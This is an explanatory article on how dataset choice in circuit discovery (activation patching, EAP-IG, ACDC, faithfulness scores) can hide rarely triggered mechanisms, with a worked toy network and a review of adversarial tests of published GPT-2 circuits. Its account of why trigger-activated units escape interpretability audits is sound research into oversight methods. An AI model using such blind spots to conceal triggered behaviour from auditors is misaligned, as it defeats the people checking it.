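# How the choice of dataset shapes circuit discovery and hides rarely triggered mechanisms in neural networks

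## How circuits are found and where the dataset enters

Circuit discovery is a family of techniques for explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. Researchers collect inputs on which the network shows the behaviour, measure how much each internal part contributes to the output on those inputs, and keep the parts that contribute most. Those parts and the connections between them make up the circuit. The circuit therefore explains the behaviour on the chosen inputs, and it leaves out any part that those inputs never activate. For example, if part of a language model acts only when a rare phrase appears in the text, and none of the chosen inputs contains that phrase, the part's measured contribution is zero. Testing the circuit on more inputs of the same sort does not reveal the omission, because the missing part is inactive on those inputs too.

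### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information at each position separately. Finally, the network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

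The components communicate through the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared channel where the embeddings go in first, and each head or MLP block then reads from the channel, computes something and adds its result back. Because the results add up, a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 directly, so the graph of the network has an edge from each component to every later one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that is still the favourite subject of circuit studies. They aimed for circuits that keep 1 or 2% of those edges.

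### Activation patching

The basic experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Hanna and colleagues use subject–verb agreement as an example. After "The keys on the cabinet" the model should continue with "are", and after "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Call the plural prompt clean and the singular one corrupted, and take as the metric the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". To test one component:

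1. Run the network on the clean prompt and note the metric.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation, that is, the numbers the component outputs.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let everything downstream carry on from there.

If the metric falls, the component carried something that the clean answer depended on. Researchers then repeat the third step for every component of interest. They can also patch a single edge, so that only one later component receives the replacement and the others still receive the original.

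Patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising or resample ablation, and it tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric and use logic gates to show why. If component C acts only when A and B both deliver the right signal, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C instead acts when either A or B delivers the signal, noising A alone has no effect, because B still delivers it, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. A null result under noising is therefore ambiguous even on the inputs tested, because the component may be idle or another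 component may be compensating for it.

### Scoring every edge at once

Exact patching costs one run of the network per component or edge, for every prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the runs with a linear approximation. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, and write $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the output of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt. The input of $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching the edge shifts that input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. For a small shift, the resulting change in the metric $M$ is roughly

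$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v M$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean run, in other words how fast the metric moves as each number in that input moves. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything the formula needs, for all edges together. Nanda's estimate for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 Small, was a 30,000-fold saving. (His original version denoised, with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. The form above is the one now usual for edges, known as edge attribution patching or EAP.) He offered the method for generating hypotheses that exact patching would then check, and noted that in this role overlooking an important component is a much worse error than flagging an unimportant one.

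The score is a product, so it is zero when either factor is zero. The gradient may be zero only at the point where it is measured. Suppose the metric equals some input $a$ up to the value 1 and stays at 1 for larger values of $a$, and that $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching $a$ lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but EAP gives $a$ a score of 0 because the metric is flat at $a = 3$.

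Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted prompt's embeddings $z'$ and the clean prompt's embeddings $z$:

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

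They use $m = 5$. In the toy case, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Using more points brings the score closer to the true effect of −1.

Averaging gradients does not affect the other factor in the score, $z'_u - z_u$. If $u$ outputs the same numbers on both prompts, this difference is zero and so is the score, whatever the gradient. Exact patching also gives zero, because it overwrites the activation with an identical copy. A component whose output changes only in response to a trigger therefore scores zero under both methods when neither prompt contains that trigger.

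### The pruning loop of ACDC

An older algorithm avoids gradients and removes edges one at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with $H$, a copy of the full graph $G$, and walk through it from the output back to the input. At each component they take the incoming edges in turn. They tentatively remove an edge, which means giving it its corrupted activation, and call the result $H_{\text{new}}$. The edge goes for good if

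$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the dataset. The researcher picks the threshold $\tau$. The edges that remain form the circuit. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small has to supply a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC tests each edge with the previous removals still in place, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result, as it did in one of the ACDC experiments.

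By 2026 ACDC and plain EAP serve mostly as baselines. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) runs both, along with EAP-IG, as comparison methods. EAP-IG is the usual choice, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), which offers all three methods, recommends it as the default. Consistent with this, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that one variant of EAP-IG did best on average and that exact patching became too slow as models grew. Other methods learn which edges to keep by optimisation, and according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) they usually find sparser circuits. Activation patching remains standard as a direct causal test, and EAP and EAP-IG approximate the effects it measures.

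### Measuring faithfulness

Having found a circuit $C$, researchers check whether it does the job alone. They run the network on clean inputs while every edge outside $C$ carries its corrupted activation, and compare the outcome with the intact network. The usual score, in the form that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give it, is

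$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The function $m$ is the metric on the test inputs, here the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the corrupted prompt. (This $m$ is unrelated to the number of steps in EAP-IG.) $m(G)$ is its value for the full network, $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit is left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when every edge is corrupted, which is equivalent to running the network on the corrupted prompt. For example, if the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3 for the full network, −1 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the circuit, then $f = (2.4 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.85$.

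A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network on this metric, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the fully corrupted baseline. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, it exceeds 1 when the circuit omits components that reduce the network's preference for the right answer.

### Four places where the data enters

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the results of all these methods vary with the threshold, the metric, the direction of patching and the data. Papers still typically report one fixed circuit. The data enters at four points: the clean inputs, the corrupted inputs, the averaging and thresholding that turn scores into a circuit, and the test set.

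Tasks in circuit discovery have no formal specification. Rai and colleagues note that the dataset stands in for one, so "subject–verb agreement" means in practice whatever sentences somebody collected or generated, often by filling the slots of a few templates with a program. Keeping the dataset narrow is useful because a vaguely defined behaviour yields a tangle of several circuits, and Conmy and colleagues considered it intractable to explain a language model on all of its training inputs. But narrow datasets can miss circuits. Nanda thinks of a model as an enormous mass of circuits, some common and important, and many so niche that they do not matter on the vast majority of inputs. For example, he describes neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to particular tokens in the terms-and-conditions footer of the shopping site Etsy. A dataset of templated subject–verb agreement sentences would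 not activate those neurons.

**Corrupted inputs.** Patching results depend as much on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the clean prompt locates the parts that register the language. Heimersheim and Nanda, who give this example, describe patching as a way to trace the difference between two prompts.

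Nanda sees this cancelling as the purpose of the technique. Any prompt activates many circuits at once, such as one that detects English text and another that detects that a name should come next. If the two prompts match in all these respects, those circuits behave the same way in both and drop out of the comparison, which leaves the circuit under study. Nanda also points out that a patching result can explain how a model picks the right name, given that it is predicting a name, without explaining how it determines that a name should come next.

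A component that is active on every input can therefore still score zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this in a tiny hand-built transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. The network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one attention head needs each token's position to compute it. Because positions are the same in every input, resample ablation replaces the position signal with an identical copy, and the edge that carries it appears unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zeros instead makes the edge appear essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that neither circuit is the true one until someone decides whether working out positions is part of the task.

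Setting activations to zero has a drawback too, since it can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Most current work still uses corrupted prompts, and all the EAP variants covered in *Beyond Patching* (2026) require one that lines up with the clean prompt.

In the workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, researchers score every edge on every example, average the scores and rank the edges. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. An edge that matters a great deal on a few examples can be left out because its average score is low. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that noticed some edges help the right answer in one sample of a task and hurt it in another. The team filtered out edges whose sign was unstable, and its circuits matched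 the full models closely. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may work partly by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. If they are right, the filter improved the benchmark score by discarding some of the components that a search for rarely triggered mechanisms would need to keep.

Instead of averaging across examples, Li and Subramani find a circuit for each example separately and keep the components that recur in at least a given share of them. With EAP-IG and a threshold of half the examples, the shared components make up a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit. When a component has to appear in every example, the mean is 38.5%. The rest of each circuit varies between inputs, and the researcher chooses the threshold. Recent work also finds circuits for single prompts, which removes the averaging, but someone still has to choose the prompt.

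Good practice is to keep the test inputs separate from the discovery inputs. Li and Subramani use 1,000 examples per task to find circuits and another 200 to evaluate them. For one of its tasks, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Separate test inputs guard against a circuit that works only for particular names, but not against one that omits a mechanism the whole family of sentences fails to trigger. In the faithfulness test, components outside the circuit take their corrupted activations. For an untriggered component, the corrupted activation equals the clean one, so omitting the component doesn't change $m(C)$, and the circuit can score a perfect 1 without it.

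Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results apply to the prompt distributions used to obtain them and do not show how the model behaves elsewhere. They advise searching with narrow variations and then confirming the circuit on a wide distribution that varies everything it is supposed to depend on. This is a stricter test than putting new names into an old template, but it still varies only what the researcher has thought of, so it can miss a trigger that nobody suspected.

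## A small network whose rare rule gets a score of zero

In a network small enough to work out by hand, it is possible to see exactly when a rare mechanism drops out of the scores. The following network is an invented example, and nobody trained it. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5), \qquad y = 4h_1 - 20h_2$$

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The input $s$ represents the cue the task is about, such as a plural noun, and equals 1 in clean prompts and 0 in corrupted ones. The input $t$ equals 1 if the prompt contains a rare trigger phrase and 0 otherwise. The output $y$ is the metric, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A fraction $p$ of the clean prompts contain the trigger.

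| Prompt | $s$ | $t$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Clean, with trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −6 |
| Corrupted, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −10 |

The network's common rule is to answer "are" for a plural noun. Its rare rule reverses that answer when the trigger is present, which changes the output from +4 to −6.

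### The score of h2 on three datasets

Since $y$ is a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, patching a unit changes $y$ by its corrupted value minus its clean value, multiplied by its weight. Attribution patching therefore gives the same answer as exact patching for these two units. The score of $h_1$ is (0 − 1) × 4 = −4 on every prompt. The score of $h_2$ depends on where the trigger appears.

If no prompt contains the trigger, $h_2$ is 0 on both the clean and corrupted prompts, so its score is 0 × (−20) = 0.

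The score is still 0 if some of the clean prompts contain the trigger but each corrupted prompt changes only the noun. The trigger then stays in the corrupted copy, so $h_2$ is 0.5 in both prompts. Patching replaces it with an identical value, as with the position signal in Miller and colleagues' hand-built transformer, so the score is 0 even on prompts where $h_2$ reverses the answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, mention a similar problem inside attention heads. A head uses a vector called a query to select which earlier positions to read from, and patching the query may have a negligible effect if it is the same on both prompts. Partly for this reason, they also score the head's output.

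Finally, suppose the corrupted copy loses the trigger along with the plural noun. On a triggered prompt, $h_2$ then scores (0 − 0.5) × (−20) = +10, which is larger in absolute value than the score of $h_1$. On all other prompts it scores 0, so its mean over the dataset is $10p$. At $p = 0.001$ the mean is 0.01, compared with an absolute value of 4 for $h_1$. The two would rank equally only if 40% of the clean prompts contained the trigger.

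So a score at or near zero can arise in four ways:

| Mechanism | Trigger in the clean prompts | Trigger in the corrupted copies | Mean score of $h_2$ | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (the weight on $h_2$ is 0) | any | any | 0 | there is nothing to find |
| Unsampled | never | never | 0 | prompts that contain the trigger |
| Averaged out | in a fraction $p$ | never | $10p$ | the scores of individual prompts |
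| Cancelled | in a fraction $p$ | wherever the clean prompt has it | 0 | corrupted copies without the trigger |

(Kramár and colleagues use "cancellation" for something else, a component whose direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers. In the table it means that the clean and corrupted activations are equal.)

The last three rows describe the same network with the same weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a component's importance score as a random variable that depends on how the clean and corrupted prompts are drawn, rather than as a fixed property of the component. Circuit discovery estimates the mean of this score over the joint distribution of clean and corrupted prompts. For $h_2$, the true mean is $10p$ under one way of corrupting prompts and 0 under another.

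### Better approximations do not help

Gradient methods are approximate, and their accuracy matters one step earlier in the network, for the edge from $t$ to $h_2$, because the effect of that edge passes through the bend in the ReLU. If the clean prompt lacks the trigger and the corrupted prompt has it, exact patching of the edge takes $y$ from 4 to −6, an effect of −10. EAP gives 0 because the gradient of the ReLU is zero at $t = 0$. EAP-IG with five points gives −8.

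Kramár and colleagues found this kind of false negative in the language model Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching missed were attention queries and keys (the vectors compared to compute attention weights) at points where the attention function was nearly flat. They removed many of the errors by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

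Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order correction instead. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, their estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{HVP}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

The extra term accounts for how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch. In models of up to 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearities in the rest of the network rather than to the curvature of the patched component. Their theory assumes smooth functions, but ReLU has a corner. Its second derivative at $t = 0$ is zero, so the corrected score for the edge is still 0. Their multi-step version, which splits the patch into smaller steps and re-measures the gradient at each one, gives the edge a score of −8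 with five steps.

None of these corrections helps when the data contain no trigger or when both copies contain it, because $\delta$ and the exact effect are then both 0.

### A circuit that scores 1.0025 and reverses the answer

Suppose the corrupted copies lack the trigger, which is the most favourable of the three settings for $h_2$. A researcher ranks the units by mean score, starts with $h_1$ and checks the faithfulness of the circuit $\{h_1\}$. The full network averages $m(G) = 4 - 10p$ over the clean prompts. With $h_2$ at its corrupted value of 0, the circuit outputs 4 on every prompt, and with both units corrupted the output is 0. At $p = 0.001$,

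$$f = \frac{4 - 0}{(4 - 0.01) - 0} = \frac{4}{3.99} \approx 1.0025$$

The circuit's faithfulness score of 1.0025 clears the usual target of 80%, so the search would stop here. Yet the circuit is wrong on every triggered prompt, where it outputs 4 and the full network outputs −6. Adding $h_2$ would fix all of these prompts but only change the score to 1. The score looks suspicious only when triggers are common, such as at $p = 0.1$, where it is 1.33.

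A measure can give the rare rule very little weight even if it doesn't average the outputs before comparing them. Méloux and colleagues also use circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. If a positive $y$ means "are" and a negative one means "is", the circuit error of $\{h_1\}$ is $p$, or 0.1%.

A dataset that keeps the trigger in the corrupted copy hides the problem more thoroughly. In the faithfulness test, $h_2$ is left out of the supposed circuit but still contributes its corrupted value, which is 0.5 on triggered prompts. The circuit therefore outputs 4 − 10 = −6, just as the network does. The score is exactly 1, and comparing outputs prompt by prompt also reveals no errors.

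Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the averaging problem in their own definition of importance. Some components in their experiments had a real and significant effect on only one clean prompt. In a task with sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Jessica", they saw a few components that responded only to a particular name. Averaging over the dataset gives such components little importance, and they note that this may or may not be what the researcher wants. This seems right, because a researcher studying how the model usually picks a name can ignore these components, but one checking whether it ever picks a name in some other way needs to find them.

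### Other ways to combine the scores

Replacing the mean with another summary can greatly change the score of $h_2$. When corruption removes the trigger, the median score of $h_2$ is 0 for any $p$ below one half. The maximum is 10 if the data include at least one triggered prompt, so ranking by the maximum would put $h_2$ first. But it would also rank highly any component with a single, unusually high score.

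Positive and negative effects on different prompts can also cancel. Suppose the researcher replaces $h_2$ with its average over the clean prompts, $0.5p$, instead of a value from a corrupted prompt. The effect is $10(1-p)$ on triggered prompts and $-10p$ on the others, so the average over all prompts is exactly 0 for every $p$. Kramár and colleagues prevent this cancellation by taking the absolute values of their estimates before averaging. Doing the same here gives $20p(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 at $p = 0.001$ and still far below 4.

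How scores are combined also matters in trained models. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using prompts where the model has to supply a later year, and compared each resulting circuit with a reference circuit. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit from summed scores had a similarity of 0.571 to the reference, and the circuit from median scores had 0.086. Both had a circuit error of 0.20, so the error gave no reason to prefer one to the other. (These differences needn't come from rare mechanisms, since a few edges near the cut-off can also change a small circuit a great deal.)

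One of their suggestions for making circuits more stable is that future algorithms penalise edges whose scores vary a lot across the dataset. This would make $h_2$ even harder to find, because the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 32 at $p = 0.001$. When they measured exact patching scores in GPT-2 Small, the same ratio was often about 0.5. Like the filter on edges with unstable signs, the penalty would remove rare mechanisms along with noise.

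### How many prompts it takes to see a trigger

If prompts come independently from a population in which a fraction $p$ contain the trigger, the chance that none of $n$ prompts contains it is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 prompts, this chance is 0.37 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.00001$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, a researcher needs about 3,000 prompts at $p = 0.001$ and about 300,000 at $p = 0.00001$.

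The same calculation can also bound how often the trigger occurs. Setting $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.003$, so 1,000 prompts without a trigger show with 95% confidence only that triggers occur in fewer than about 0.3% of prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still receive up to about 3,000 triggered prompts a day. The bound holds only for the population the prompts were sampled from, so even a million prompts from a template that can't produce the trigger would reveal nothing about it. Similar arithmetic limits what a sample can show about the worst percentiles of a circuit's error.

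Resampling the data is a poor substitute for collecting more. In bootstrap resampling, researchers draw new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and repeat circuit discovery on each. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times per task and model. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a different method, CEAP, finds circuits with faithfulness comparable to those of EAP-IG and at least as much overlap when the data change.

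Such checks are worth running, but the circuit $\{h_1\}$ would pass them. If the original 1,000 prompts contain no trigger, no resample contains one either, so every run returns $\{h_1\}$ and the Jaccard index is 1. If the original data contain one triggered prompt, about 37% of the resamples miss it and the rest include it at least once. The mean score of $h_2$ is then 0.01 times the number of copies in the resample. This never comes close to 4, so the circuit is still $\{h_1\}$ every time.

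A statistical check by Kramár and colleagues addresses the problem more directly, because it is meant to bound the effect of components that attribution patching has missed. It patches random subsets of the remaining components on prompts drawn from the dataset and uses Welch's t-test to put an upper limit on the size of any one effect. The test assumes that effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which the team found mostly true in its data. But the effects of $h_2$ are extremely skewed, at 0 on 99.9% of prompts and 10 on the rest. If the sample contains no trigger, every measured effect is 0, so the measurements have no spread and the upper limit is also 0.

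### Two networks with identical scores

When the data contain no triggers, no way of combining the scores will help. We can prove this by comparing the network with a copy in which the weight on $h_2$ is 0 instead of −20, so that $y = 4h_1$.

1. On every prompt in the data, clean or corrupted, $t = 0$ and therefore $h_2 = 0$. The two networks give the same outputs.
2. Patching replaces a value of $h_2$ with a value from another prompt in the data, which is also 0. Multiplying it by −20 or by 0 makes no difference, so the two networks also give the same outputs after patching. This is true for any combination of units or edges and for noising as well as denoising.
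3. A rule that picks a circuit using only those outputs and scores has identical information about both networks, so it must pick the same circuit for both.

If the rule picks $\{h_1\}$, it leaves out a unit that the original network uses, and if it picks $\{h_1, h_2\}$, it includes a unit that does nothing in the twin. The weight could also be +20 or −2,000 without changing any measurement on trigger-free data, so those data put no limit on how wrong the circuit could be on a triggered prompt.

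Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data might solve, from non-identifiability, where even infinite data would not single out one circuit. When a trigger has $p = 0.001$, more data might solve the problem if someone looks at individual prompts. But the two networks are non-identifiable on a population of prompts that excludes the trigger.

The argument applies only to rules that use only outputs and patching scores. Anyone who reads the weights can see the −20. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h_2$ is also −20, even on trigger-free prompts. EAP computes that gradient but multiplies it by an activation difference of zero, so the score is zero.

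A large weight shows that $h_2$ could have a strong effect, but not what activates it. In this network we can also see what activates it, because $t$ is a named input. In a language model, the input to such a unit would be a mixture of what many earlier components had written to the residual stream, and we would have to work out which text produces that mixture. Methods that decompose the weights are meant to make this easier.

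Another option is to force $h_2$ to a value that it never takes in the data. Setting it to 0.5 on an ordinary prompt changes the output from 4 to −6, which distinguishes the network from its twin. Kramár and colleagues rule this out by definition, since their replacement values always come from real prompts. They have reason to, because if $h_2$ were $\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2)$, which is 0 for both possible values of $t$, forcing it to 0.5 would have the same effect even though no input could produce that value. The experiment shows what a unit could do if it were active, but an input that activates it must still be found.

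Units in real networks are rarely hidden this completely. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU, which don't go completely flat below zero. With GELU in place of ReLU, $h_2$ would be about −0.15 on trigger-free prompts, and the gradient of $y$ with respect to $t$ would be about −2.6 instead of 0, which someone examining raw gradients could notice. The patching score would still be 0, because $h_2$ would have the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts. In practice, a unit like $h_2$ would probably respond a little to other features that differ between the two prompts. Its score would then be small instead of exactly zero, but small scores are also easy to discard.

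### Every subcircuit of a trained XOR network

The invented network is convenient because its mechanisms are known in advance. The LessWrong series *Which Circuit is it?* tries a similar exercise on small trained networks. The main one computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has so few neurons that the series can test every possible subcircuit. Several give the right answer on all four inputs, and the two best, numbered 34 and 44, remain tied even when the inputs become noisy or unusually large.

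The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changes the values of neurons inside the full network. If a subcircuit is a complete explanation, changing a neuron outside it should not change the behaviour. This holds for both candidates when the new values are close to those produced by the four ordinary inputs, but it fails for every subcircuit when the values are far outside that range. The neurons outside a subcircuit are harmless only within their normal range, much as $h_2$ is harmless at 0 but reverses the answer at 0.5. The parallel is incomplete because the post doesn't show that any input would push those neurons so far.

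*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post, runs patching tests on the same two candidates using the four ordinary inputs. Many subcircuits score perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity. Number 34 stands apart from the rest in tests that patch everything outside the subcircuit. These tests check whether the remainder of the network can restore the answer without the subcircuit, and whether corrupting the remainder spoils the answer. Versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different edges still all get the same scores, and the post suggests studying the network's parameters instead of its activations.

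The tests of the XOR network used all four of its ordinary inputs, so its ambiguity does not come from an unsampled trigger. Several subcircuits each account for the full set of answers. In the invented network, however, a single triggered prompt is enough to show that $\{h_1\}$ is wrong, provided that the corrupted copy omits the trigger and someone checks that prompt's score before averaging.

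## Published circuits tested on their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three circuits that other researchers had published. They measured how far each circuit's output was from the full model's on a million pairs of prompts, then looked at the worst pairs as well as the average.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The best known of the three circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small does this. John's name appears twice and Mary's once, so the model can find the answer by listing the names, discarding any that occur twice and giving the one that is left. The circuit for these steps has 26 attention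 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and note its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
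| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

The S-inhibition heads mostly signal where the first "John" is, and to a lesser extent the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position part of the signal, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name part lowered it to 1.77.

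They generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and used each template with the first two names in either order. The names came from a list of 100, and the places and objects from a short list of common words. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

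Wang and colleagues also tried sentences that the templates can't produce. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, so both names occur twice before the answer. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens on the templates, and Wang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover this behavior. These results show that the model fails, but not whether the circuit would fail in the same way. Comparing the two requires running both on the same prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did.

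### The docstring and greater-than circuits

The second circuit completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of Python functions. If a function's parameters include "fields", "model" and "old", in that order, and its docstring has described the first two, the circuit should predict "old" next. Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit in a small model with no MLP blocks (*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, 2023). They warned that it recovers at most half of the model's performance, so some failures were to be expected.

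The third circuit handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that the last MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small raise the probability of end years later than the start year.

### A million pairs for each circuit

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the same data distributions that Conmy and colleagues used. They paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, for a million pairs. They ran each circuit while resample-ablating all the edges outside it.

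They then compared the circuit's prediction with the full model's. If $M(x)$ is the model's distribution over next tokens for the clean prompt $x$, and $C(x,\tilde x)$ is the circuit's distribution when the corrupted prompt is $\tilde x$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde x)\big)=\sum_w M(x)_w \ln\frac{M(x)_w}{C(x,\tilde x)_w}$$

where the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 3 then corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a divergence of 9 to about 0.01%.

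| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The maximum divergence is more than five standard deviations above the mean for IOI and docstring, and about three for greater-than. But the means are also high. The median for IOI is 5.12, so the circuit diverged widely from the model even on a typical pair. A circuit that had missed only a rare mechanism would instead have low divergences on most pairs and very high ones on a few.

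### Kisses, necklaces and a parameter called "file"

Of the ten worst IOI pairs, four involve giving a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball. The worst of all is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The dataset has only eight objects (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), so three or four of the ten pairs could easily have romantic objects by chance. The full million pairs give better evidence. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped them by object and place, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces in the highest percentiles, though it also did poorly on some other objects and combinations. The pattern was clearer in earlier versions of the experiment, which used one fixed corrupted prompt.

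To explain these measurements, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when romantic objects appear. They call this a plausible hypothesis and leave finding the mechanism to future work. If they are right, these parts of the trained model would correspond to $h_2$ in the invented network.

The trigger would not be rare in this dataset, though, because a quarter of the prompts contain a kiss or a necklace. Discovery more likely missed such parts because the original corrupted prompts changed only the names. The kiss stayed in both versions of a prompt, so a component that responded only to the kiss would have had the same activation in both. This is the "cancelled" case in the earlier table.

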